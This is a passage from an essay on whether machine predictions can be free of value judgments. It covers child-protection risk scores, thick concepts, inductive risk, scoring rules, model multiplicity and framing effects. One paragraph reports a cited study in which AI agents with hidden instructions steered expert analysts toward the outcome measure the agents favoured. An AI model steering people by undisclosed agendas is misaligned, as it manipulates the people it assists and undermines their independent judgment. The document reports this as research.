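Many children suffer serious abuse or neglect without entering such a programme, because the programme has no room, a judge decides against it, or nobody reports the case. The list therefore directs caseworkers to children who resemble the agency's past cases. A child with a relative who had been through the agency was almost nine times as likely to get a high-risk prediction. Children who were citizens got one at 1.62 times the rate of foreign children, many of whom don't appear in the records because they lack an identity number.

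The developers could nevertheless point to a score of 0.94 on a common measure of how well a model ranks cases, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, explain what is wrong with stopping there. A test score supports a claim about the test's own target, and any broader claim needs further assumptions, which somebody has to state and defend. Going from "this model ranks separations well" to "this model finds the children in most danger" requires the assumption that the state separates the children in most danger. The audit gives good reasons to doubt it. (The model also missed about one in four of the separations.)

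The evidence comes from the auditors' anonymised summary, because the bodies that commissioned the audit never released it. Galdon Clavell and Magaard assume the system is still running, but they can't say whether anyone acted on their advice.

### Names that evaluate

*Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) discusses an employer who wants software to pick out good employees and defines a good employee as one who is rarely late. If immigrants are poorer on average and live further from work, this definition puts them at a disadvantage even if they do the job better. Even if the employer had perfect records of lateness and could forecast it perfectly, someone could accept the records and still object that skill matters more than punctuality.

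"Good" is an obvious case because people use the word almost only to evaluate. Words such as "treacherous" and "brave" also describe, and the philosopher Bernard Williams called the concepts behind them *thick*. Facts determine whether these words apply, since a man who runs from every danger is not brave, but calling someone treacherous also gives people a reason to avoid him. Hilary Putnam used the example of "cruel". A historian who writes that a king's cruelty caused a rebellion is both explaining the rebellion and condemning the king, and Putnam argued that no one can neatly separate the two.

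R. M. Hare held that a thick word has separable descriptive and evaluative parts. "Cruel" might mean "causes suffering on purpose", plus disapproval. If so, a machine could predict the descriptive part and leave the disapproval to people. John McDowell replied that someone with no grasp of the disapproval would not know how to apply the word to new cases. A dentist who deliberately causes pain may not be cruel, but children who leave one classmate out of every game may be, even if they hurt no one physically. Cruel acts seem to have in common that people object to them in a particular way.

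Machine learning weakens McDowell's argument in one respect, because a model trained on enough labelled examples may learn to apply "cruel" to new cases about as people do, whether or not it shares their disapproval. But such a model predicts what its labellers would call cruel. If they became less tolerant of teasing, their labels would change even if the children's behaviour did not. So the labellers' values determine what the model is predicting, even if its predictions are accurate.

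Anna Alexandrova, a philosopher of science at Cambridge, has studied how this affects research on well-being. She calls a claim *mixed* if it states an empirical relationship and the definition of at least one of its variables presupposes a value judgment. "Long commutes reduce well-being" is an example. People with long commutes might feel worse from day to day but be just as satisfied with their lives, perhaps because they have bigger houses. The claim would then be true if well-being means feeling good and false if it means being satisfied with one's life. More data about commuters won't settle which definition is right.

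Alexandrova does not think researchers should avoid such claims, but she worries that they will impose their values on people who don't share them, or fail to notice that they have made a value judgment. She recommends that they state the judgment openly and check whether the result depends on it. If commuting makes people both feel worse and become less satisfied, researchers don't yet have to settle the dispute over definitions. If the result depends on the definition, she wants the people affected to have a say in choosing it.

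"Recidivism" means a relapse into crime, so although it sounds more factual than "well-being", it depends on what a society decides is a crime. Statisticians then have to decide whether to count arrests or only convictions, and over what period. Of 100 people who leave prison, perhaps 45 are arrested again within two years, 30 are convicted, and 8 are convicted of a violent offence. A model could predict any of these correctly, but a judge who sees only "risk of recidivism: 45 percent" may think it refers to violent offences. Arrests are also an imperfect measure of reoffending, since they depend partly on where the police patrol. Similar problems arise when an AI guardrail has to estimate the chance that an action will cause harm.

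### Asking about facts and asking about rules

One way to avoid predicting an evaluative target is to break it into factual features. People write a rule, such as "no large dogs in this building", a machine detects whether a dog is large, and simple logic determines whether the rule is broken. *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) tested whether this procedure gives the same answers as people who apply the rule themselves.

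The researchers invented four rules: a dress code, a school meal policy, a pet code for apartments and guidelines for online comments. Each rule prohibited three features. The pet code, for example, prohibited dogs that were large, badly groomed or aggressive-looking. For each rule, the researchers collected 2,000 photographs or comments. Twenty people looked at each item and said which features it had, without seeing the rule. If someone ticked any of the three features, the researchers counted that response as a violation. Another twenty people saw the rule and said whether the item broke it.

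In principle the two groups should have agreed, apart from chance, but the people asked only about features produced more violations under all four rules. The average gap was less than 8 percentage points for clothes and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. The difference was statistically significant for 37.8 percent of individual meals, but for only 3.5 percent of individual comments. Chance alone could produce that 3.5 percent at the 5 percent significance level used, so the evidence for comments is the average gap, not the differences on particular comments.

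People who know the setting may interpret the features differently, since an outfit may show a lot of skin for an office but not for a party. To test whether this explains the gap, Balagopalan and colleagues told a third group about the setting but not the rule. For meals and dogs, this made no significant difference to the average answer, and in all four settings a gap remained between this group and the people who judged violations.

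The researchers then trained models on each set of labels and tested them against people's direct judgments. In every setting, the models trained on factual labels were less accurate and more often reported a violation where people saw none. Accuracy fell by about as much as if the researchers had corrupted 20 to 40 percent of the training labels or discarded 50 to 95 percent of the data. An employer or landlord who relied on such a model would enforce the rule more harshly than people who judged violations directly.

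Balagopalan and colleagues conclude that normative judgment "cannot be neatly decomposed into factual prediction and rule application", but their best guess about the cause supports a weaker conclusion. They think people give the benefit of the doubt when a mistake could hurt someone. Suppose a rule bans large dogs, and a labeller is 60 percent sure that a dog counts as large. If asked only whether the dog is large, she says yes, because that is more likely than not. If asked whether it breaks the rule, she may consider it three times as bad to bar an acceptable dog as to admit an unacceptable one. She would then need to be 3 / (1 + 3), or 75 percent, sure that the dog is large before saying yes, so she says no.

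On this account, her judgment has two parts, a probability and a threshold, and the factual labels failed because each was a yes or no given at the wrong threshold. A system that predicted how sure people are about a dog's size and applied a threshold they had agreed on might do much better. But Balagopalan and colleagues found that disagreement over the facts did not closely match disagreement over violations, so one threshold may not fit every item.

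It is also unclear what the 60 percent refers to. A rain gauge can check a forecast of rain, but the labeller can already see the dog, and no later event will show whether it was "really" large. Her 60 percent can only be checked against what other people would say, so a model trained to produce such figures is predicting how people use a word.

### Who chooses the question?

Defenders of the division of labour can accept nearly all of this, because in their view people choose the questions, using whatever values they like, and the machine's answers are neutral. Ernest Nagel, an American philosopher of science, argued similarly in 1961 that a physiologist can report that an animal is anaemic, meaning that its blood falls short of some standard, without judging that anaemia is bad. Likewise, once a committee has defined well-being as a questionnaire score, anyone can predict that score without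 endorsing the definition.

This reply works when people know what the target is and can challenge it. That eventually happened with the hospital software, when outsiders learned that it predicted cost, tested the consequences, and persuaded the manufacturer to try something else. But Obermeyer and colleagues say it was unusual to have access to a commercial algorithm's inputs, outputs and objective. The reply fails for the child-protection score, which forecasts separations. The people who used the score had not chosen that target, and a caseworker who thinks it shows a child's risk of vulnerability has no reason to object.

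A few words rarely specify fully what to predict. In *The Costs of Pretending That There Are Data-Generating Probability Distributions*, Höltgen and Williamson (2024) trained models to predict people's incomes from US census data for the four largest states, using either the most recent year or the last four years. The two versions were about equally accurate, but for around 10 percent of people their predictions differed by at least 10 percent. Höltgen and Williamson argue that probabilities about people are constructed and that there is no true one to find. Even if one rejects that argument, someone has to choose the population, and accuracy does not settle the choice here. That choice can put a person on the other side of a threshold.

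Past decisions can also make it unclear what a model is predicting. Suppose a child-protection hotline receives calls about 100 children with similar records. The agency investigates 80 of the cases and sends help, and does nothing about the other 20. Within six months, it receives another call about 8 children in each group. A model trained on all the records will give such a child a 16 percent risk of another call, while a model trained only on the cases without an investigation will give 40 percent. Both are correct. The first figure is the risk if the agency carries on as before. Provided the two groups were otherwise alike, the second is the risk if the agency does nothing, which is what a worker needs to know when deciding whether to investigate.

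People increasingly leave such details to AI. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, 2026) tested whether eleven models from OpenAI and Anthropic wrote code that predicted the outcome without intervention in three tasks of this kind, in child welfare, health care and employment. When the prompt gave no hint, the six older models never did so in the child-welfare and health-care tasks. The five newer models did so in 23 percent of child-welfare answers, 2 percent of health-care answers and 78 percent of employment answers. When the prompt specified the target, the necessary assumption and the procedure, the rate was 99 to 100 percent. The newer models also nearly always predicted the right outcome when the prompt just described how the agency's decisions affect outcomes.

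A defender of separating prediction from value judgment could cite the last two results, since the models answered the right question once people had asked it. The low scores are also a little unfair. The child-welfare prompt asked for a model of repeat calls to "inform future screening decisions", and predicting the calls in the records is a literal reading of that. In 57 percent of the newer models' child-welfare answers without a hint, the text acknowledged that past decisions had affected the outcomes, but the code did not correct for it. For example, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra explained that its predictions described risk under past screening practices, not risk without services. An analyst who read that explanation carefully would learn that she had the wrong forecast, but one in a hurry might just run the code.

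Leaving the choice of what to predict to a person is less reassuring when the AI system helping them has been instructed to favour one option. Zhang and Coston cite a 2026 study by Anthropic in which expert analysts worked with AI agents that had random instructions to favour one outcome measure over another. In 92 percent of cases, the expert chose the measure that the agent favoured. The experts were free to choose another measure, but a different random instruction would usually have led them to a different choice.

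## Which errors an imperfect predictor should make

Even when everyone agrees on what to predict, any predictor will sometimes be wrong. A model that misses fewer tumours will usually flag more healthy people by mistake, and developers who cannot reduce both errors at once must decide which to tolerate. Philosophers of science have debated since the mid-twentieth century whether scientists facing this choice can avoid a value judgment. The debate concerns *inductive risk*, the risk of harm from wrongly accepting or rejecting a claim on incomplete evidence.

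The philosopher Richard Rudner gave a well-known version in 1953, and Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, quotes it before attacking it. It runs as follows:

1. Scientists, in their work as scientists, accept or reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis.
3. So a scientist who accepts a hypothesis has to decide that the evidence for it is strong enough.
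4. How strong is strong enough depends on "the importance, in the typically ethical sense, of making a mistake".
5. So scientists, in their work as scientists, make value judgments.

Suppose tests on a sample of roller-skate bearings give a 99.9 percent probability that the whole batch is sound, and tests on a sample of polio vaccine give the same probability that the batch contains no live virus. A manufacturer might reasonably ship the bearings and hold back the vaccine, because a mistake about the vaccine would be much worse.

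Jeffrey agreed that anyone who accepts a hypothesis has to weigh how bad it would be to be wrong, but he concluded that scientists should not accept hypotheses at all. The hypothesis about the vaccine is the same whether the vaccine is for children or for pet monkeys, but a vet might be content with a probability of 99 percent while a doctor wants 99.999. If the scientist accepts the hypothesis, the doctor takes too great a risk, and if she rejects it, the vet goes without a vaccine worth using. A threshold set for the most demanding user is too strict for all the others, and a scientific law has so many uses that no single threshold could suit them all. Jeffrey proposed that the scientist give the doctor and the vet the same probability and let each of them decide, which is what Carla and Dan did with their 15 percent.

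Jeffrey was not fully satisfied with his view that scientists assign probabilities to hypotheses rather than accept them. It requires a good theory of how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis, and it does not look much like scientific practice, since physics textbooks print Maxwell's equations without a probability attached. Rudner had already argued that a scientist who settles on a probability of 99.9 percent has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 99.9 percent. Jeffrey replied that scientists need not accept hypotheses about probabilities any more than other hypotheses. But he considered Rudner's objection one of the weightiest, and allowed that such difficulties "may be fatal for that theory". He insisted only that they could not rescue the view that scientists accept hypotheses.

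Rudner's rejoinder is stronger in practice than in principle. Someone who simply finds herself 99.9 percent sure has not obviously chosen anything. But a statistician who reports a 15 percent risk has chosen a sample, some variables and a type of model, and other reasonable choices might have given 12 or 18 percent. She also had to decide when to stop checking, and how long she should check depends on what people will use the number for. In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), Douglas revived the argument and applied it to these earlier steps as well as to the final verdict.

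Opinion remains divided. Henschen (2021), in *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?*, argues that Rudner's modern defenders, including Douglas, have failed to refute Jeffrey. *Inductive risk* (2022) concludes that an idealised scientist who reasons perfectly with probabilities need not make value judgments that undermine value-free science, though she sometimes should.

### From scientists to algorithms

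In 2024, Johnson's *Are Algorithms Value-Free?* applied a particularly strong form of the argument to machine learning. It argues that even a superhuman engineer, immune to commercial pressure, could not build an algorithm free of values. One reason is inductive risk. A program that recognises human shapes can be right 75 percent of the time if it turns on the lights in an office, but it should be nearly perfect if it stops a self-driving car from hitting pedestrians.

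Johnson's other reason is that data always fit more than one conclusion. Any program that learns from examples therefore needs further assumptions, such as a preference for simple models, and Johnson doubts that anyone can choose these on purely factual grounds. For example, when US regulators approved the sleeping pill Ambien in 1992, the recommended dose was the same for men and women, because the trials had not accounted for average differences in metabolism. Twenty years later, researchers found that doctors had been prescribing women nearly twice what they should take, and that many women were still impaired when they drove the next morning. Leaving out those differences looked like a purely scientific simplification, but it treated men as the standard case and harmed women.

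Johnson then considers Jeffrey's reply, which applied here means that the algorithm only updates probabilities on a fixed body of evidence and people do everything else. Johnson repeats Rudner's rejoinder, but grants that computers may come closer than scientists to ideal reasoning with probabilities, and leaves open whether they could do so without being influenced by values. Johnson's main answer is that limiting the algorithm's role in this way would do very little to keep values out, because most programs go beyond probabilities to classify, rank or filter, and the assumptions that produced the probabilities would remain.

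The point about classifying describes how people use machine learning now, and anyone who wants machines only to predict can accept it and ask for programs that report probabilities instead. A single vision model could report the probability that a shape is human, with the lights coming on at 50 percent and the car braking at 1 percent. But the model would then have to distinguish a 1 percent chance from a 0.1 percent chance, which would never matter to someone who had built it for the lights. Inductive risk therefore affects how good the probabilities are in the ranges different users need.

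In *Values in Machine Learning* (draft, December 2025), Sterkenburg sets inductive risk aside and examines Johnson's argument about assumptions, finding parts of it "too quick". The assumptions cannot all come from data, but the rest need not come from moral or political values, because they can come from knowledge of the subject. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues built a neural network to read handwritten digits. They based its design on beliefs about handwriting, namely that a feature worth detecting in one part of an image is worth detecting elsewhere, and that shifting a digit slightly does not change which digit it is. They also kept the number of adjustable parameters low, for the mathematical reason that a more restricted model is more likely to do as well on new images as on its training images.

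A sceptic can ask what ultimately justifies such assumptions, as David Hume asked about all reasoning from past to future. But Sterkenburg points out that if nothing can justify that reasoning, moral values can't either.

The same example also involved choices that the facts did not determine. LeCun and colleagues trained the network to minimise squared error because the number of misread digits gives a training algorithm no slope to follow. They drew the network's starting weights at random from a range that suited its design, and they treated zip codes from mail passing through Buffalo, New York, as representative enough of handwriting. Sterkenburg concludes that turning good reasons into a working program inevitably involves such judgments, but leaves open whether mere convenience belongs with the social and ethical values that Johnson has in mind.

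The belief about shifted digits is not a hidden value judgment, since it would be just as true if the post office cared about something else. Squared error is harder to classify. It treats misreading a 1 as a 7 the same as misreading a 7 as a 1, but a bank that reads cheques might think the first error much worse. LeCun and colleagues may have had no opinion on this, but using squared error had the same effect as judging the two errors equally bad.

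### Can the evidence set its own standard?

Jeffrey tried to do without thresholds for accepting a claim. Uygun Tunç and Tunç (2025), in *Is the value-free ideal of science untenable?*, keep the thresholds and argue that science can set them without moral or political values. Their main example is statistical significance. A field that uses a level of 0.05 accepts a 5 percent chance of announcing an effect when there is none. Rudner's defenders say that a field can justify any such level only by considering the harm from each kind of error.

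Uygun Tunç and Tunç reply that facts about a field justify its conventional significance level, at least roughly. Given the field's usual sample sizes and the share of its hypotheses that turn out to be true, some level gives the best balance between finding real effects and avoiding false ones. Particle physicists use a much stricter level than psychologists because these quantities differ between the fields. Psychologists apply the same 0.05 level to hypotheses that feminists favor and hypotheses that conservatives favor, which also allows researchers to compare and combine their results.

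Uygun Tunç and Tunç add that using social values to set the significance level would make things worse. Suppose researchers relax the level from 0.05 to 0.09 when testing whether a drug causes breast cancer, because missing the danger would be worse than a false alarm. The line between 0.0899 and 0.0901 is then as hard to defend as the old one, and there are more false alarms. Someone who disliked the conclusion could use the same reasoning to set a standard that no evidence could meet. Uygun Tunç and Tunç prefer to separate whether the evidence establishes a finding from whether it is good enough to act on, as the philosopher Isaac Levi did in 1960. Officials may sensibly act on weak evidence without anyone treating the claim as established, and engineers use Newton's mechanics although they know it is false.

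In *Inductive Risks and Evidential Thresholds*, a later version of the paper, Uygun Tunç and Tunç (2025) base their argument on reliability. They hold that a procedure justifies its conclusions if it controls errors well over many uses and researchers, and that freedom from values is an ideal that science approaches in the long run.

This is a good answer to the charge that thresholds are arbitrary, but choosing "the best balance" requires a value judgment. Suppose researchers test 1,000 hypotheses, 100 of them true, with samples large enough to detect 80 percent of real effects at the 0.05 level. They will report 80 real effects and 45 false ones. At the 0.005 level, the same samples would yield only about 50 real effects and 4 or 5 false ones. The stricter level therefore loses 30 discoveries and avoids about 40 errors. It is better only for someone who thinks a false finding is more than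 about three quarters as bad as a missed one.

That person may care only about knowledge, so Uygun Tunç and Tunç can fairly say that the values involved are internal to science. But that person is still judging how much one outcome matters compared with another, and people outside science who rely on the findings, or on a machine's forecasts, may not share that judgment.

### Rules for scoring forecasts

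Machine learning's closest equivalent to a shared significance level is a shared loss function. Two are especially common for events that either happen or don't. Squared error is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Its average over many forecasts is the *Brier score*. Log loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened.

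Both are proper scoring rules, which means that a forecaster expects the best score if she reports the probability she believes. If she believes p and reports q, her expected squared error is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

Her report affects only the first term on the right, and that is zero when q = p. Absolute error, the plain size of the gap, seems just as natural but is not proper. If she believes that a patient has a 15 percent risk, reporting 15 percent gives her an expected absolute error of 0.255, and reporting zero gives her 0.15. A model trained this way would learn to output zero for everyone with a risk below one half. (All of this assumes that the forecast does not affect the event.)

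A forecaster who knows the true probabilities and reports them expects to do best under every proper scoring rule. When nobody knows them, which forecaster scores best can depend on the rule.

| | Forecasts | Total squared error | Total log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1.00 | 2.77 |
| B | 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.02 | 0.96 | 3.94 |

B has the lower squared error and A has the lower log loss. Nearly all of B's loss comes from the last forecast, which has a squared error of 0.96 and a log loss of 3.91. The squared error of a single forecast can't exceed 1, but log loss has no upper limit.

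Real forecasters can change rank just as easily when the scoring rule changes. Merkle and Steyvers, in *Choosing a strictly proper scoring rule*, compared ten members of the public who answered the same 21 questions about world events. The rankings by Brier score and by log loss had a correlation of only 0.15, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. One person who liked extreme forecasts came third by Brier score and last by log loss. Another person was sixth by Brier score but first under a different proper rule, which gives more importance to forecasts of high probability. Ten people is a small group, but the result is at odds with earlier researchers' conclusion that the choice among the popular rules hardly affects the ranking.

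### The thresholds inside a scoring rule

The statistician Mark Schervish explained in 1989 what these rules disagree about. Imagine a crowd of people who will use a forecast, one for each possible decision threshold t. Scale their stakes so that each loses t by acting unnecessarily and 1 − t by failing to act when the event happens. Carla, whose threshold is 10 percent, stands to lose 0.1 or 0.9, which is the same ratio of one to nine as before. Now add up the crowd's losses, giving the person at threshold t a weight of w(t). If the forecast is f, then

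loss if the event happens = ∫ (1 − t) w(t) dt, from t = f to 1

loss if it does not happen = ∫ t w(t) dt, from t = 0 to f

The first integral covers people who failed to act because their thresholds were above the forecast, and the second covers people who acted unnecessarily because their thresholds were below it. Schervish showed that a scoring rule for yes-or-no events is proper exactly when it has this form, for some weight that is never negative. A constant weight of 2 gives squared error. A weight of 1 / (t(1 − t)), which is largest for thresholds near 0 and 1, gives log loss.

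This makes it possible to see who gains from each forecaster in the example.

| Threshold | With A's forecasts | With B's forecasts | Better forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2% | Acts on all four events | Acts on all four | Equal |
| 2% to 50% | Acts on all four | Misses one | A |
| 50% to 99% | Misses all four | Misses one | B |
| Above 99% | Misses all four | Misses all four | Equal |

B has a slightly better Brier score than A because its squared error is 0.71 higher for people in the second row but 0.75 lower for people in the third. Log loss gives more weight to low thresholds, which changes these differences to 3.22 and 2.05, so A scores better. Carla and Dan, whose thresholds are 10 and 20 percent, would both do better with A.

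Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* that log loss weights thresholds for acting evenly over the logarithm of the odds. People whose thresholds lie between odds of 1 to 100 and 1 to 10 therefore count as much in total as people whose thresholds lie between 1 to 10 and even odds. Under squared error, the second group counts about five times as much as the first, so log loss is more suitable for rare disasters, where people want to act on small probabilities.

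Many researchers evaluate classifiers by accuracy, the share of cases a model classifies correctly, usually with a cutoff at 50 percent. This treats false positives and false negatives as equally bad. In criminal sentencing, as Flores and colleagues note, it equates wrongful imprisonment with wrongful release. They had a language model examine 2,610 papers from three conferences in 2024. At two of the three, accuracy was the most common measure, appearing in more than half of the papers that evaluated binary classifiers. The Brier score and log loss, which cover a wider range of trade-offs between the two errors, were both rare.

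The area under the ROC curve is a popular measure of how well a model ranks cases. For a calibrated model, it amounts to averaging its performance over thresholds, with each threshold weighted by how often the model gives that score. The weight given to a missed cancer therefore depends partly on the model being tested.

Flores and colleagues propose averaging only over thresholds that people might plausibly have. If doctors would order a biopsy at somewhere between 5 and 20 percent, the score should count only the mistakes that could affect a decision in that range. On the four events, A would do better on such a score, because its forecasts lead everyone in the range to act. Whoever designs the loss function has to choose the range, and she can do that only by finding out what the users care about. If she doesn't choose one, the loss function still contains a set of weights, and she may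 not know what they are.

### Does log likelihood have a preference?

Schervish's result helps to assess a claim by LawZero, the organisation developing Scientist AI. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues contrast two classifiers. They write that the first, which maximises log likelihood (equivalently, minimises log loss), has no goals because its objective is "a natural consequence of making observations". The second gives double weight to one class of cases, and they say that it does have a preference.

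Training a classifier to put extra weight on missed disease builds a value judgment into its forecasts. Suppose a developer counts every sick patient twice in the training loss. For a patient whose true risk is p, the model now minimises its loss by reporting 2p / (1 + p), so a risk of 15 percent becomes 26 percent. A patient who wants treatment only if his risk is above 20 percent would then accept a treatment he should refuse. The forecast now depends on how much the developer worries about missed disease. Under ordinary log loss, which counts each patient once, the best report is 15 percent regardless of the developer's worries.

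The contrast is less sharp when a model isn't good enough to find the true probability. Anyone who knows about the double counting can undo it by converting each report q to q / (2 − q), which turns 26 percent back into 15. Double counting followed by this correction is a proper scoring rule. Its weight at threshold t is the weight in log loss multiplied by 2 / (1 + t), a factor that falls from 2 at the lowest thresholds to 1 at the highest. Both methods therefore reward reporting the true probability, but they differ in which users' decisions suffer least when the model gets it wrong.

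If a model is too simple to match the true risks, squared error and log loss can favor different versions of it, however much data the developer collects. Suppose half of a hospital's patients have a 2 percent risk and half have a 55 percent risk, and the developer must choose between two models. The first predicts 0.1 percent and 55 percent, so it is wrong only about the low-risk patients. The second predicts 2 percent and 45 percent, so it is wrong only about the high-risk patients. Compared with a perfect forecast, the second model's extra squared error is 28 times the first's, but the first model's extra log loss is about twice the second's. Someone who would act on a 1 percent risk, because the disease is deadly and the treatment mild, should want the developer to use log loss, while someone with a threshold of 50 percent should want squared error.

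LawZero could reply that none of this favours one state of the world over another, which is what it means by a preference. Swapping the labels for sickness and health would not change the log loss. Log loss can also be justified without referring to users. The probability a model gives to a series of observations is the product of the probabilities it gives to each one, given those before it. The sum of the log losses therefore measures how probable the model made the data, which is the quantity Bayes' rule uses to update beliefs.

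This reply seems right about goals. A developer can choose log loss without thinking about anybody's stakes, and the choice does not give the model a goal. But log loss is neutral only in treating sickness and health alike. It gives more weight to a person who would act at a probability of 1 percent than to one who would act at 50 percent, so a developer whose users would all act at 50 percent would have a reason to change it.

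### Equally accurate models that disagree

Even after the developer has chosen a loss function, several models may have the same score. *Model multiplicity* means that models are equally accurate overall but disagree about individuals, as the income models that Höltgen and Williamson trained on different years did. Two classifiers that are each wrong about 100 of 1,000 patients may disagree about as many as 200 of them.

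Suppose a hospital has records of 400 patients and two simple models, one based on smoking and the other on age.

| | Patients | Fell ill | Smoking model | Age model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older smokers | 100 | 30 | 22.5% | 22.5% |
| Younger smokers | 100 | 15 | 22.5% | 7.5% |
| Older non-smokers | 100 | 15 | 7.5% | 22.5% |
| Younger non-smokers | 100 | 0 | 7.5% | 7.5% |

Each model assigns a risk of 22.5 percent to 200 people, of whom 45 fell ill, and a risk of 7.5 percent to another 200, of whom 15 fell ill. Both models are therefore calibrated, and every scoring rule in this section gives them the same score. Suppose Carla and Dan are younger smokers, with a risk of 15 percent. If the hospital uses the smoking model, both will accept treatment, which is a mistake for Dan, and if it uses the age model, both will refuse, which is a mistake for Carla.

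The developer has to pick a model and can't use the scores to decide. If she tosses a coin, no value judgment influences the forecasts, although the coin toss determines who gets treatment. If she picks the smoking model because she would rather see younger patients treated than older ones, her values change the forecasts for half the patients, and nobody can tell this from the overall accuracy.

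In this example, a model that used both facts about each patient would be better. It would give Carla and Dan 15 percent, and a check for multicalibration across the four groups would reveal the faults in the other two models. But once a model uses so many details that too few similar patients remain to compare, the developer faces the problem Johnson describes, where more than one model fits the data.

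She could also average the models. Fornasiere and colleagues intend the Scientist AI to do something similar with theories that fit past observations equally well. In the example, the average for younger smokers is 15 percent, which is correct, but for older smokers it is 22.5 percent, although 30 percent fell ill. The average also depends on which models she includes and how she weights them, and Sterkenburg notes that philosophers generally accept that no set of starting weights is neutral. If she adds a second model that relies on smoking and weights all three equally, the average for younger smokers rises to 17.5 percent. With six smoking models and one age model, it rises above 20 percent, so Dan accepts the treatment. She may be able to defend her weights with what doctors know about smoking and age. If that knowledge doesn't settle the weights, the models' accuracy gives her no reason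 to prefer Dan's mistake to Carla's.

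## Choosing which predictions to report, and how to word them

Even a hospital with a perfect model has to decide what to tell its patients. Suppose it can give a patient a correct probability for each of 50 possible outcomes of an operation, from infection to chronic pain, over four time spans. It can do the same for four other treatments and for no treatment. That makes 1,200 probabilities, but the appointment lasts fifteen minutes, so a doctor or a program has to pick perhaps five and put them into words.

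*Selection* means choosing which outcomes, time spans and options to mention. *Framing* means choosing between descriptions that state the same facts but lead people to decide differently. Either can change what Dan does without changing any of the 1,200 numbers, so checking the numbers against events would not reveal a problem. Suppose a surgeon who likes to operate mentions the 90 percent of patients who recover and omits the 5 percent who develop chronic pain. Each figure passes the test for hidden value judgments, but the report as a whole fails because a surgeon with other preferences would have written a different report from the same evidence.

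### Two descriptions of one disease

The best-known example of framing is in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, by the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1981). They asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes for fighting it. One group read descriptions of the programmes' outcomes in terms of lives saved, and another in terms of deaths.

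| Wording | Certain programme | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved (152 students) | 200 people will be saved: 72% chose this | One-third chance of saving all 600, two-thirds chance of saving nobody: 28% |
| Deaths (155 students) | 400 people will die: 22% chose this | One-third chance that nobody dies, two-thirds chance that all 600 die: 78% |

If 600 people would otherwise die, the two rows describe the same programmes. Tversky and Kahneman found the same reversal among university faculty and physicians.

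They explain it by supposing that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that each further life adds less to the value of the gain or loss than the one before. For example, the value might grow with the square root of the number of lives. Someone whose reference point is 600 deaths would then value the certain programme at √200, or 14.1, and the gamble at a third of √600, or 8.2, so she would choose the certain programme. Someone whose reference point is no deaths would see the certain programme as a loss of √400, or 20, and the gamble as a loss of two thirds of √600, or 16.3, so she would choose the gamble.

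Here the wording of the forecast helped to determine people's utilities. That is a problem for the division of labour, which assumes that people already have utilities and need only probabilities from the machine. However, both programmes lead to 400 deaths on average, and people who are nearly indifferent between two options are easy to sway. Framing would probably matter much less to someone choosing between 400 deaths and 100.

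A forecaster can also influence a choice by how she divides the possibilities. Tversky and Kahneman cite a study of an imaginary vaccine that cuts the risk of a disease from 20 to 10 percent. People liked the vaccine less when told it was effective in half of all cases than when told it was fully effective against one of two equally common strains.

Presenting decisions separately can have a similar effect. Tversky and Kahneman offered 150 students two choices at once. One was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25 percent chance of gaining $1,000, and the other was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75 percent chance of losing $1,000. The sure gain and the risky loss were chosen together by 73 percent of the students. That pair gives a 25 percent chance of winning $240 and a 75 percent chance of losing $760. The opposite pair gives a 25 percent chance of winning $250 and a 75 percent chance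 of losing $750, which is better whatever happens, but only 3 percent chose it. When another 86 people saw the two pairs already added up, all chose the better one.

Language models can be just as inconsistent when they make the decision. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026), each model read about a risky choice, could open up to four of seven cards with further information, and then chose a safe option or a gamble. Even with the cards, changing the wording shifted the rate of safe choices by more than 10 percentage points in 12 of 18 comparisons, and two models kept gaps of 28 to 66 points. Not all models have this weakness, as the paper also cites research by Ge and colleagues that found reasoning models largely insensitive to this kind of framing. When a model is sensitive to framing, the wording of another program's output could determine what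 it does.

### Rounding a probability to a word

Many advisers can't report a number because their employer or audience expects a category, such as "likely" or "medium confidence". In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* (2012), Steele uses this to revive Rudner's argument without assuming that scientists accept or reject hypotheses. Even a scientist who follows Jeffrey's advice may have to convert her probabilities into someone else's terms. Steele describes a scientist deciding between "medium" and "high" confidence (quoted in Blessenohl and Sarikaya's *Science advice*, 2022). The scientist has to guess which policy each phrase would lead to, and consider how bad that policy would be if the claim were true and if it were false.

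Suppose an adviser thinks there is a 28 percent chance that a pollutant is toxic. She may say "low confidence", which officials take to mean about 10 percent, or "medium confidence", which they take to mean about 50 percent. One official thinks leaving a toxic pollutant unregulated is four times as bad as regulating a harmless one, and so will regulate if the chance of toxicity is above 20 percent. Another thinks it is one and a half times as bad, which makes the threshold 40 percent. Both will regulate if the adviser says "medium", and neither will if she says "low".

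| | Expected loss after "low" | Expected loss after "medium" | Better word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official with a 20% threshold | 0.28 × 4 = 1.12 | 0.72 × 1 = 0.72 | Medium |
| Official with a 40% threshold | 0.28 × 1.5 = 0.42 | 0.72 × 1 = 0.72 | Low |

The evidence is the same in both rows, and the better word depends on how bad each mistake would be. An adviser who doesn't know the officials' views, or who writes one report for both officials, has to choose a word that suits one of them better than the other.

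Blessenohl and Sarikaya object to letting advisers choose their wording based on its consequences. An official can reject a campaigner's moral arguments, but he can't safely ignore scientists. If their moral views affect what they say about toxicity, those views will influence his policy without his agreement. Blessenohl and Sarikaya think it doesn't help much if the scientists declare their values, because an official who isn't an expert can't work out what they would have said without those values. They propose that advisers say whatever will make the official's own probability most accurate.

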